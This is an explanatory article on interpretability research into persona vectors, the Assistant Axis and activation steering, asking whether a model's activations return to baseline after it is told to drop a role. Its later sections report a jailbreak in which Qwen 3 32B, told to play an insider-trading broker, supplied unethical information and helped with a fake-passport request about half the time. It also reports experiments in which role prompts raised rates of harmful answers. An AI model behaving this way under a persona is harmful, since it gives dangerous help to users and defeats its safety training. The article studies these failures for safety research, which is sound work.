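# Does a language model's internal state return to baseline when it is told to drop a persona? Tests with persona directions in activation space

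## What is measured: personas, activations and persona directions

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train chat models further so that the continuation reads like the replies of one particular helpful character, which researchers call the default Assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to casting. In its first round of training, a model learns to imitate a huge range of characters, and the developers then pick one to put on stage. The model can still imitate the others, so if a user asks for a detective or a ghost, the replies will usually sound like one. Each of these characters, with its traits and way of speaking, is a persona.

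Suppose a user asks a chat model to talk like a pirate, and it does so for several turns. The user then writes "stop being a pirate now" and asks how long to boil an egg. This message is a counter-prompt, meaning one intended to end a persona and restore the earlier one. The model answers in plain English that seven minutes will do, so the counter-prompt worked, judging by the text.

But the text is only the last step of a long computation. Even if the reply looks normal, the computation behind it may still differ from what it would have been if nobody had mentioned pirates. Researchers can investigate this in models with openly published weights by recording the numbers computed inside them. What they can learn depends on which numbers they record and what they compare them with.

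### Where a persona could sit inside a model

A model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes two parts in each layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes the token's own vector. Each part adds its result to the vector and passes the sum on. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its numbers at a given token and layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

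Attention lets an old persona affect a new reply. At every layer, the model computes and stores a key and a value for each token, roughly a label and some contents. For each later token, it computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and adds a mix of the best-matching values to that token's residual stream. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 such links between the 101st token in Llama 3 70B and the tokens before it (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). So while the model writes about eggs, it can read the keys and values stored for every earlier pirate sentence.

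A model therefore has no single internal state, because it computes a new activation vector for every token at every layer. The weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, are the same before and after the counter-prompt, so they cannot account for any difference in activations. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a model produces essentially the same activations if it processes the same transcript twice. Only the conversation carries over, so any trace of the pirate persona remains because the pirate's words are still in the context and still affect the activations at later tokens.

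The activations over the egg reply will almost certainly differ somewhere if the conversation included a pirate, because the earlier text is different. A more useful test is whether they differ in the respects that made the earlier replies sound like a pirate. To run it, researchers need a way to pick out those respects from thousands of numbers.

### Persona vectors

Much interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside these models, rests on the finding that many properties of a text correspond to directions in the residual stream. The further a vector lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in July 2025. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the core steps, which are to record the activations when the model exhibits the trait and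 when it does not, and take the difference. The work mainly covers three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up) in two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Two later works reimplemented the method and describe it step by step. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) begins with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. For each trait, it uses five prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. One prompt for evil is "Your responses should demonstrate evil intentions, focusing on harming people and causing suffering." The model then answers the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.

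A model trained to be harmless may refuse to play evil, and its refusals would end up in the average for evil. So a second language model scores each reply out of 100, once for the intended trait and once for coherence, and Wu and Henriksson keep only replies that score at least 50 on both. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to models without chat training, and they state that the subtraction finds a meaningful direction only if the replies are filtered this way.

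For each surviving reply, the researchers average the activations at a chosen layer over all the reply's tokens. Call this average h. The persona vector is then

v = (mean of h over replies with the trait) − (mean of h over replies with the opposite trait)

Because both sets of replies answer the same questions, most of the effect of subject matter cancels out, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets. That should include the trait, but it can also include vocabulary. A pirate vector built this way would reflect words like "arr" as well as anything deeper, so a reply in plain English would score lower on it partly because of its wording.

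Second, the direction runs from the opposite trait to the trait, for example from kind to evil, rather than from neutral to evil. A reading of zero therefore has no special meaning, and in particular it does not mark where the default Assistant sits.

To test whether a direction causes a trait or merely accompanies it, researchers add the direction to the residual stream while the model is writing, which is called steering. Anthropic reports that steering with the evil vector produced talk of unethical acts and steering with the sycophancy vector produced flattery, so these vectors do affect what the model writes. However, more than one direction can produce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from many stages in the training of one model, OLMo-3-7B. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of that training, which means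 the two were more than 70 degrees apart. Yet the early vectors still steered the finished chat model toward the same traits. A return to baseline along one direction therefore doesn't show that the model also returned to baseline along another direction for the same trait.

### The Assistant Axis

Computing a persona vector requires a named trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general measure, which tracks how far a model is from its default character, whichever other character it is playing. The study used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

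Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions were chosen to draw different answers from different characters, and one asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the replies into full role-play, with no mention of being an AI; partial role-play, where the model still identified as an AI but showed a few of the role's attributes; and no role-play. For each role, Lu and colleagues treated full and partial role-play separately, dropped any group with fewer than ten replies, and averaged the activations over all reply tokens in each remaining group to get a role vector.

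The default Assistant got the same treatment: 1,200 replies to the same questions, some with no system prompt and the others with bland ones such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is again a subtraction:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of all fully played role vectors)

Activations with a high value along this direction resemble the default Assistant's, while those with a low value resemble the average played character's. The pirate is one of the 275 roles, and in Qwen its vector is among the five least similar to the default Assistant's activation.

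Lu and colleagues arrived at this definition using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. For the role vectors, the first principal component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the nearer end of this component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. So the main way personas differ inside these models seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

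The axis and the first principal component are similar but not identical. Their cosine similarity is above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer, where Lu and colleagues took most of their readings. That is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular, but it still allows an angle of almost 45 degrees. Beckmann and Butlin use "Assistant Axis" as shorthand for the first component itself, but Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

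Steering also changes how the model identifies itself. Given a system prompt that assigned it the role of a debugger, Qwen 3 32B answered a question about its name with "Qwen" and described itself as a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues took 18,777 Assistant replies from a collection of ordinary chats and measured how much of the variation in activations falls within persona space, the space spanned by the components of the role vectors. The share was between 19.4 and 33.6 percent, depending on the model. The rest, about two thirds or more, probably concerns content and syntax. A persona measure ought to ignore such variation, for example the difference between a reply about eggs and a reply about tax law. These percentages are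 for the whole of persona space, while the Assistant Axis is a single direction.

### From a direction to a reading

Given a direction v and an activation vector h, the projection is a single number that tells how far h lies along v:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖ = (h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d) / √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²)

To compute the projection of h onto v, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides by the length of the vector v. Geometrically, the result is the signed distance from the origin to the point where a perpendicular from h meets the line through v.

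The formula does not specify which h to use. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a tool that takes h from the last token of the system prompt, before the model starts writing. Lu and colleagues average over all the tokens of a reply. That average depends on the reply's wording, so in the boiled egg example it would partly reflect the end of the pirate talk, which readers can already see in the text. A reading taken just before the reply avoids this problem but is affected by the wording of the user's message, which here contains the word "pirate".

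A projection score can't be interpreted on its own. In *Neural Transparency*, the scores for different traits fell on quite different scales even after division by the length of the vector, and each needed its own rescaling. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which they can define as the range of projections the same model gives on matched questions when nobody has induced the persona. For example, with invented figures, if a model's projections on cooking questions normally run from 9 to 11, a reading of 10.4 after the counter-prompt is at baseline, and a reading of 7 is not.

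Even a reading in the middle of that range can mislead, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let the Assistant Axis run along x, so that v = (1, 0). Before the pirate persona appears, the state is (10, 0), and its projection is 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10. During the pirate turns, the state moves to (2, 6), and its projection is 2. After the counter-prompt, the state is (10, 6). Its projection is 10 × 1 + 6 × 0 = 10, the same as at the start, but the state is 6 units from where it began. The projection does not depend on the second coordinate, and a real residual stream has thousands of such coordinates.

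The leftover 6 may matter to the persona, though sometimes such a remainder surely has no bearing on it. There is evidence that a good part of what makes a character distinctive lies off the axis. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon prompts led to more harmful replies.

Their technique of activation capping is more direct evidence. It changes the activations while the model runs, according to the rule

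h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection (for a v of length 1) and τ is a floor. The rule raises any projection below the floor to the floor and changes nothing else. With a floor of 10, the pirate state (2, 6) becomes (10, 6). When Lu and colleagues applied the rule to Qwen in a conversation that assigned it a criminal role, the model still took on the role, but it now refused the harmful requests or redirected them toward legal alternatives. The rule kept the projection within the Assistant's range throughout, so this result does not show how often a model gets into such a state without intervention. It does show that a model can play a role while its projection is Assistant-like.

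*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same point using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector down into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. The model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, replied either as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The characters kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others, with more additions in deeper layers. At layer 22 of 34, the researchers counted 26 features for concepts such as "dog" or "teacher" in the role-play setting, against 7 in the Assistant setting. This is a small model with four characters, and the counts cover only the features that passed a strict filter (196 out of 26,364 at that layer), though the main findings also held in Llama-3.1-8B. If this is right, "return to the Assistant" is a slightly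 misleading phrase, because much of the Assistant stays active during role-play. A counter-prompt would have to remove what the persona added, and measuring along a single axis may not show whether it has.

Something similar seems to hold for personas produced by fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the misaligned character that appears after training on several kinds of bad data occupies a structured set of directions rather than one universal axis.

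### Four possible outcomes

After a counter-prompt, we can check whether the reply reads as normal and whether the projection is at baseline. There are four possible combinations of results.

| | Projection at baseline | Projection away from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Reply reads as normal** | Reversion in behaviour and along the measured direction | Residual shift: normal text, altered activations |
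| **Reply still in persona** | The persona persists where the direction does not register it | The counter-prompt failed |

If the egg reply still mentions rum and the projection is still low, the result needs no explanation. If the reply is plain and the projection is back in its usual range, it is reasonable to conclude that the model has reverted, but only along the direction measured, since the state (10, 6) would fall in the same cell.

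In the other two outcomes, the text and the projection disagree. A pirate reply with a baseline projection suggests that the measurement is being taken in the wrong place, as it would be for the capped Qwen. A plain reply with a shifted projection is harder to interpret because at least three things could produce it. The persona might still be partly active and able to return if a later question allows it. The activations might simply encode the fact that there was a pirate earlier in the conversation, which a model needs in order to answer a question like "what were we talking about before?" Or the shift might come from the counter-prompt's own mention of pirates rather than from the earlier turns. All three could give the same number. To separate them, researchers have to change one thing at a time, either the history behind an identical piece of text or the activations themselves.

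## Persona vectors under different prompts: how closely the reading follows behaviour

A return to baseline is informative only if the projection onto the persona vector changes when the model adopts the persona. If the projection hardly changes when a model becomes sycophantic, we can't use a normal reading after the counter-prompt to judge whether the persona is gone. So we need to know how closely these readings follow behaviour when researchers change the persona on purpose.

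### Graded system prompts

Chen and colleagues tested this in the work that introduced persona vectors. For each of their three traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. They combined these prompts with different user questions, ran them on the same two small models, and compared the projection for each combination with how strongly the reply showed the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues scored the traits with GPT-4.1-mini and checked its ratings against human ones.

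Anthropic reports that each vector was active before the model began to write, on the prompts that led to evil, sycophantic or hallucinated replies. A reading at that point can't reflect the wording of the reply, though it can reflect the wording of the system prompt.

The main criticism is that the correlations between projection and behaviour come mostly from differences between types of prompt, and are weaker when prompt type is held fixed. Nadaf (2026) raises this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and Chen and colleagues state the same limit themselves.

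An invented example shows how far apart the two correlations can be. Suppose four replies under a prompt that discourages evil have projections of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and evil scores of 0, 10, 0 and 10. Four more, under a prompt that encourages evil, have projections of 7, 7, 9 and 9, and scores of 80, 90, 80 and 90. Across all eight replies the correlation is 0.94. Within either prompt it is zero, because the replies with higher projections are no more evil than the others. In general,

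covariance(projection, score) = average covariance within a prompt type + covariance between the averages of the prompt types

and in this example the second term supplies everything.

For a residual shift, the correlation within a prompt type is the one that matters. We can tell a model instructed to be evil from one instructed to be kind without a persona vector. After a counter-prompt, though, we are comparing two models that both answer the egg question in plain English, one of which was playing a pirate earlier. If their projections are 7 and 10, a high overall correlation can't show whether that gap corresponds to any difference in what the models would do later.

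Counter-prompts add another difficulty because the original request to play a pirate is still in the context. If a persona vector mostly reflects which kind of instruction is present, its reading might stay shifted even when the model no longer has any tendency to follow that instruction. Still, correlations that shrink may not disappear entirely, and the experiment remains good evidence that persona vectors detect large changes.

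*Neural Transparency* offers some evidence that the readings reflect how strongly a prompt calls for a trait, not just whether it does. The study used a language model to write system prompts at five levels of each trait, with five prompts per level, and fitted a straight line between level and projection. The relationship was roughly linear for most traits and notably weak for hallucination. But the fit relates the projection to the strength of the instruction, so it doesn't show how closely either one matches the model's replies.

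Researchers can spot some of the poorer vectors in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects the examples used to build a vector back onto it. If the examples with the trait and those without it overlap along the vector's direction, a model's position along that direction is less consistently linked to its behaviour. Researchers looking for small residual shifts should therefore check this overlap first and be wary of any trait where it is large.

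### A large change in empathy with a small change in projection

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found that some persona prompts changed models' behaviour a good deal but only slightly changed the projection of their activations onto the corresponding direction. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B reply to posts by people seeking emotional support. A trained classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2 for emotional reaction, roughly how much warmth or concern it expressed. To find a direction for emotional reaction, they ran 100 replies from Reddit support threads that showed it and 100 that did not through each model, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

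They then gave the models one-line personas, such as "You are a cynical person", and compared each with "You are a person" on the same 200 posts. The cynical persona lowered the score by 0.55 in Llama, 0.74 in Qwen and 0.39 in Mistral. No persona changed the projection by more than 0.055.

The ratio of 0.74 to 0.055 means nothing by itself because the two numbers are in different units. The projection here is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1 and in practice varies over a much narrower range. Steering offers a more useful comparison. When Ha and colleagues added the direction to the activations of Llama and Mistral, the score and the projection moved together. Persona prompts could change the score a lot with much less movement in the projection, so they must have changed the score mostly by some other means.

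The result is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The drop of 0.74 came from Qwen, where the projection responded weakly even to direct steering and is therefore a poor measure. Score and projection also agreed best for the cynical persona, and the mismatch was clearer for personas that named an occupation or a social group. Ha and colleagues built the direction from the last token of each Reddit reply but averaged their readings over all the tokens of the models' own replies, which may have made the measurement less sensitive.

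A second calculation doesn't depend on the scores at all. Ha and colleagues added directions for two more components of empathy, interpreting the person's situation and asking about it, and worked out how much of each persona's effect on the activations lay within the space of all three:

share = ‖Qᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

Here d is the mean difference in activations between a persona and the plain "person", and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the three empathy directions. At layer 15 the share averaged between 2.6 and 3.1 percent, depending on the model. This is more than three random directions would capture (less than 0.1 percent), but at 3 percent d is still about 80 degrees from the space the empathy directions span.

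Much of the other 97 percent presumably has nothing to do with empathy, since a cynic also differs from a plain person in vocabulary and opinions. This is a problem for anyone who uses an empathy vector to decide whether a persona has gone, though it isn't a flaw in the vector itself. The empathy reading could be normal while nearly all of the persona prompt's effect on the activations remains. This is the same situation as the state (10, 6), but with a far larger second coordinate.

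### Which traits have a usable vector

The choice of trait matters too. Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, covering how a model behaves in general conversation and as a clinician, primary school teacher, or agent carrying out tasks. They steered the models by adding each vector at increasing strength, up to 2.5 times its length, and had a judge model score the trait in the replies from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits by how strongly each appeared without steering and how much steering added. They did not test the projection as a monitor.

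| Label | Score without steering | Average gain at full strength | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector | 1 | 6 |

The natural traits are mostly those of a good assistant. They include trustworthiness, patience and all nine of the agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. A trait that already scores 80 has little room to rise, so a small gain doesn't show that its vector is useless. But to detect a persona that makes the model less patient, the reading would have to fall as patience falls, and Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer traits downward. The traits that responded most to steering were exaggerated ones that the default Assistant lacks, and hyperbole ranked first in both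 models. Hyperbole therefore looks like a better trait than patience for tracking the pirate persona.

The standard method for building a persona vector can miss a persona that a model can still be steered toward. It produced no evil vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil replies needed for the subtraction. Zeng and colleagues then built the vector in a version of the same model that someone had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The original model's average evil score rose as high as 62, with a standard deviation of 44, so replies differed widely under the same steering. Some still refused, and the refusals appeared within the model's written reasoning.

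The labels are approximate. Moving the cutoff for the gain to 5 or 15 changed the labels of up to 10 traits per model, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own replies as well as Qwen's. The tests also included no random vectors of the same length for comparison, so part of the gain for some traits might come from disturbing the model in any direction.

### Topic moves the reading as well

The projection can stay the same when the model's behaviour changes, and it can also move when nobody has asked for a persona.

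*White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* covers 2,940 conversations between Gemma-2-27B-it and simulated users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic or diplomatic. The researchers projected the model's activations onto the main components of a trait space. Lu and colleagues built such a space from the vectors of 240 traits, using the same component analysis they used for roles.

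The model took on the user's manner without being told to. The differences between contrasting users had effect sizes of 3.4 to 6.4 (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation), where 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Text features and a separate judge model both supported the finding that the shifts in activations matched visible differences in the replies. This is the best support among the three studies for reading personas from activations, but the contrasts were strong, and the method may still miss a faint remainder of a persona.

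When users had no assigned personality, the topic category explained 53 to 64 percent of the variance in trait space. Creative writing and politics were at opposite ends of a component that runs from agreeable to antagonistic. The model may well sound more antagonistic when it discusses politics, in which case the reading is correct, but the reading is not evidence that somebody induced a persona earlier.

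The pirate test has this problem. When the user writes "stop being a pirate now" and asks about eggs, the same message changes both the persona instruction and the topic, which moves from treasure and storms to cooking. If the projection then returns to its usual range, the change of topic might account for some or all of the movement. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If projections normally run from 9 to 11 on cooking questions and from 5 to 7 on political ones (again, invented figures), a reading of 6 on a political question after the counter-prompt is normal, but it would look like a large residual shift against a baseline of cooking questions.

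The baseline therefore has to come from the same topics, and preferably from the same questions. Matching topics also makes the test more sensitive. If topic accounts for 53 to 64 percent of the variance, then 36 to 47 percent remains within topics, so the standard deviation there is about 60 to 69 percent of the overall one. A shift too small to stand out among mixed conversations may stand out among conversations on a single topic. The mirroring result suggests matching the user's tone as well, since an irritated counter-prompt could change how the model responds even if the model had never played a pirate.

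### What steering does and does not repair

Steering with persona vectors changes what a model writes, which is a good reply to much of the criticism above. Steering can make a model flatter people, which should not happen if the vector reflected only the wording of system prompts.

Nadaf offers some of the most careful evidence, although that work is mainly about fine-tuning. Nadaf identified a small set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having the model process identical replies twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Adding these directions to the unmodified model at increasing strengths raised the share of broadly misaligned replies from 0.0 percent to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

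So a large shift along a vector that has passed this kind of test is unlikely to be an accident of vocabulary, and it pushes the model toward the trait. The evidence is less helpful for small shifts, because the lower doses had little visible effect.

Steering shows that moving a model along the vector brings out the trait, but not that a model that has returned to baseline along the vector has lost it, because the trait may affect the text in other ways. Nadaf also removed the directions while an already misaligned, fine-tuned model was writing, and this eliminated only 36 percent of the misaligned replies. The removal may have been too weak, but the rest of the misalignment persisted without a contribution from the directions that could produce it.

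A direction that controls a behaviour may be a poor detector of it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 on, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the two kinds of question using the model's activations. But adding the difference between their mean activations, which is calculated the same way as a persona vector, made the model fabricate more. The direction that did make it refuse detected invented places only weakly. For another behaviour, whether the model put code fences around its output, a single direction both detected and controlled it. These are small models and neither behaviour is a persona, but the result justifies testing detection separately from control.

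Nor does successful steering pick out one direction as the right one to read. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For small changes, adding a vector v at one layer changes the model's output by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's activations. If some other vector u has no effect on the output, then Ju = 0, and

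J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

The vectors v and v + u steer equally well, but they can give different readings of the same activations h, because h · (v + u) = h · v + h · u and h · u need not be zero. Suppose v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the original state is (10, 0), and the state after the pirate conversation is (10, 6). Both states project to 10 along v, which suggests a full return to baseline. Along v + u, after dividing by its length of √2, the original state projects to 7.1 and the later one to 11.3, which is a clear shift.

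Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on five traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding random perpendicular vectors made little difference to the steered replies. Replacing the original vector with one from a different extraction method also made little difference, even when the two pointed in quite different directions. The experiments are less convincing than the algebra, because in one case the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. If such opposed vectors have the same effect, perhaps neither was having much effect.

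A shift along u may not be harmless, even though u has no influence on the output for the prompt at which J was computed. J depends on the prompt, so a component that makes no difference to a reply about eggs might affect the reply when the user next asks about ships.

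## The insider-trading conversation: a reading that returned to the Assistant range

Lu and colleagues recorded a conversation in which a model's projection onto the Assistant Axis dropped when it took on a persona and later returned to normal. The model's behaviour recovered only partly. The conversation resembles the pirate test, except that the user never tells the model to drop the persona.

The user's first message to Qwen 3 32B was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. It instructed Qwen to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. The user then asked for unethical information several times, and Qwen consistently provided it. The early replies were far from the Assistant end of the axis.

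From then on, the projection rose and fell with the questions. It fell when the user asked questions like "What is your background?", which required Qwen to invent a life story for the broker. Requests for explanations raised it. For example, the user asked how a hobby trader should do research before expanding a portfolio, a common kind of question for chat models. After enough of these explanations, the projection was back in the Assistant range.

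The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the replies that the researchers sampled at this point.

### Displaced by ordinary questions

Nobody withdrew the instruction to play a broker, and it stayed in the context to the end, so Qwen was arguably following instructions both when it explained portfolio research and when it helped with the passport. The same could happen with the pirate persona. If the user asks about tax law for five turns without telling the model to stop being a pirate, the pirate talk may well fade, and it wouldn't be surprising if it returned when the user asked about buried treasure. Lu and colleagues see the recovery as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", meaning that familiar, helpful requests pull the model back toward its default character. That seems right, but this conversation doesn't show whether a counter-prompt would have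 removed the broker persona.

Refusing half the time is still far from normal. When Lu and colleagues asked their three models harmful questions without a jailbreak, only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the replies were harmful. The comparison is rough because those questions may not have included the passport question, but the gap is large enough that the broker instruction, or Qwen's earlier in-character replies, probably still had an effect.

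It is less certain that Qwen's behaviour improved at all. Qwen had answered all the earlier unethical questions, but this one was different, since information brokers don't usually deal in forged passports. Qwen might have refused it half the time at the start as well. Testing this would require asking the passport question early in one copy of the conversation and late in another.

Timing is also a problem, because the readings in the Assistant range came from explanations that Qwen wrote before the passport question. Those explanations resembled the Assistant's replies, so it isn't surprising that their activations did too. The readings don't measure Qwen's state when it responded to the passport question.

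If all the sampled replies followed the same transcript, Qwen had essentially the same activations in every run, up to the first word of its answer. Random sampling then produced a refusal in some runs and help in others, so no measurement before the reply could have distinguished the runs that refused from those that helped. At best, a measurement could have shown that the odds were about even, and the earlier reading in the Assistant range did not show this.

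### Which messages move the reading

Lu and colleagues also tracked the projection in conversations where nobody assigned a persona. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users, each with a short backstory and a topic. The models under study had no system prompt.

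In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, their projections ended much lower. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular creative voice, and Llama drifted most when the subject was AI subjectivity. In one longer conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen's projection fell and stayed low. Later experiments on the key-value cache use the same conversation.

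A reading can also recover when there is no persona to drop. When Lu and colleagues repeated the measurement along the first principal component of persona space, the readings for some writing conversations began low and rose toward the Assistant end.

The finding about coding may not hold for much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift away from the Assistant's usual manner across 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long coding-agent sessions. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the context, which shortens the record of earlier work, did not reliably reset the drift, but a single "anchor" meant to restore the Assistant's manner largely did. The anchor is closer to a counter-prompt than anything in the broker conversation, though this result concerns what the models wrote and not their activations. The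 paper also does not establish whether all 23 models would drift in sessions they had produced themselves.

To find out what affects the projection, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to predict the next reply's projection from the embeddings. The message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the projection (R² = 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

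Projections were high after requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice, and low after messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experience, asked it to write in a specific voice, or disclosed emotional distress. This fits the broker conversation, where a request for a backstory lowered the projection and a request for an explanation raised it.

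At first sight, the 10 percent figure might seem to show that the model's previous position has a strong hold on it. It doesn't. Suppose the projection depends only on the latest message, plus some noise, and has no memory at all. The change is this projection minus the last one, and the latest message has no direct influence on the last one. Let F be the share of the projection's variance that the message explains, and ρ the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. If the relationships are linear and the noise is independent from turn to turn, then

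R² for the change = (1 − ρ)²F / [2(1 − ρ)F + 2(1 − F)]

If F = 0.6 and the messages are unrelated (ρ = 0), the result is 0.30. But users tend to stay on a subject, and if ρ = 0.5, the result falls to 0.15 / 1.4, or about 0.11. A model with no memory could therefore produce roughly the figures Lu and colleagues found.

The message did not predict the change in the projection well. This is evidence against the idea that each message moves the projection up or down from its previous value, since the message would then be a good predictor of the change.

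Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most strongly on the most recent user message rather than on its previous position. They add an important caveat, which is that the message itself depends on the conversation. Someone who has spent ten turns on a painful family history will probably write an eleventh message that shows it. The embedding of that message then contains information about the earlier turns, and the regression counts any effect of those turns as an effect of the message.

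Part of the high R² probably comes from differences between the four areas, much as the correlations for persona vectors came mostly from differences between types of system prompt. An embedding can easily distinguish a coding question from a confession, and the areas differ a good deal in their average projection. Prediction within the therapy conversations alone could be weaker. Nobody in these conversations had instructed the model to be someone else, so the regression doesn't measure how strongly such an instruction continues to affect the model after the subject changes.

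### Harmful replies one turn after a role

Another experiment, by Lu and colleagues, does involve assigned roles. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 questions unrelated to the role, which gave 2,750 first turns. They then followed each first turn with a second turn asking one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. That makes 1.21 million second turns if every combination ran once. For each first turn, they recorded the projection of the reply and the share of the 440 follow-ups that led to a harmful answer.

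The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often harmful answers followed, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This distance therefore accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in the rate of harmful answers (the correlation squared). Most of the variance remains unexplained, partly because distance from the Assistant doesn't indicate what kind of character the model is playing, as with the angel and the demon.

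The correlation alone doesn't show that a state left over from the first turn affects the second, because the system prompt that set the role was still present on the second turn. A demon prompt lowers the first projection and also encourages harmful answers afterwards, so the two would be correlated even if nothing carried over from the first reply. Comparing the ten first turns that share a role could help separate these explanations. If harmful answers were more frequent after lower projections even within a single role, the role prompt alone could not explain the correlation. Changing the system prompt before the harmful question could also help.

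A second result from the experiment is harder to reconcile with the broker conversation. First turns near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but Qwen's last replies before the passport question were in the Assistant range, and half the time it didn't refuse to answer.

The readings were probably high for different reasons. In the two-turn experiment, the questions were unrelated to the roles, so a first reply near the Assistant end usually meant that the role itself was Assistant-like, such as a reviewer or an analyst. A reviewer has no particular inclination to help with ransomware. Qwen's role was criminal, and its projection was high because the user had been asking about portfolio research. How reassuring a high reading is can therefore depend on what caused it.

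### Whether the two results conflict

The regression suggests that a new message largely resets the position on the axis, while the two-turn experiment suggests that something carries over. Both can be true if the projection is roughly a sum:

projection = effect of the latest message + effect of the role + noise

In the ordinary conversations, no one had assigned a role, so the message explained most of the variation. The two-turn experiment used the same ten questions for every role, so the differences between roles were easy to see. In the broker conversation, the role instruction stayed the same while the messages changed, and the projection changed with them.

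Adding a fixed role effect to the usual projection for each kind of reply does not fully explain the return, as some invented figures show. Suppose that explanations normally have a projection of 10 and invented backstories 6, that playing the broker subtracts 3, and that the Assistant range runs from 9 to 11. A backstory from the broker then has a projection of 3, and an explanation from the broker 7. The first explanation would move the reading most of the way toward normal, but further explanations would also be at 7, below the range. In the real conversation, the projection eventually reached the range. Either the later questions were more typical of an assistant's work than the earlier ones, or the role's effect shrank as ordinary replies accumulated in the context.

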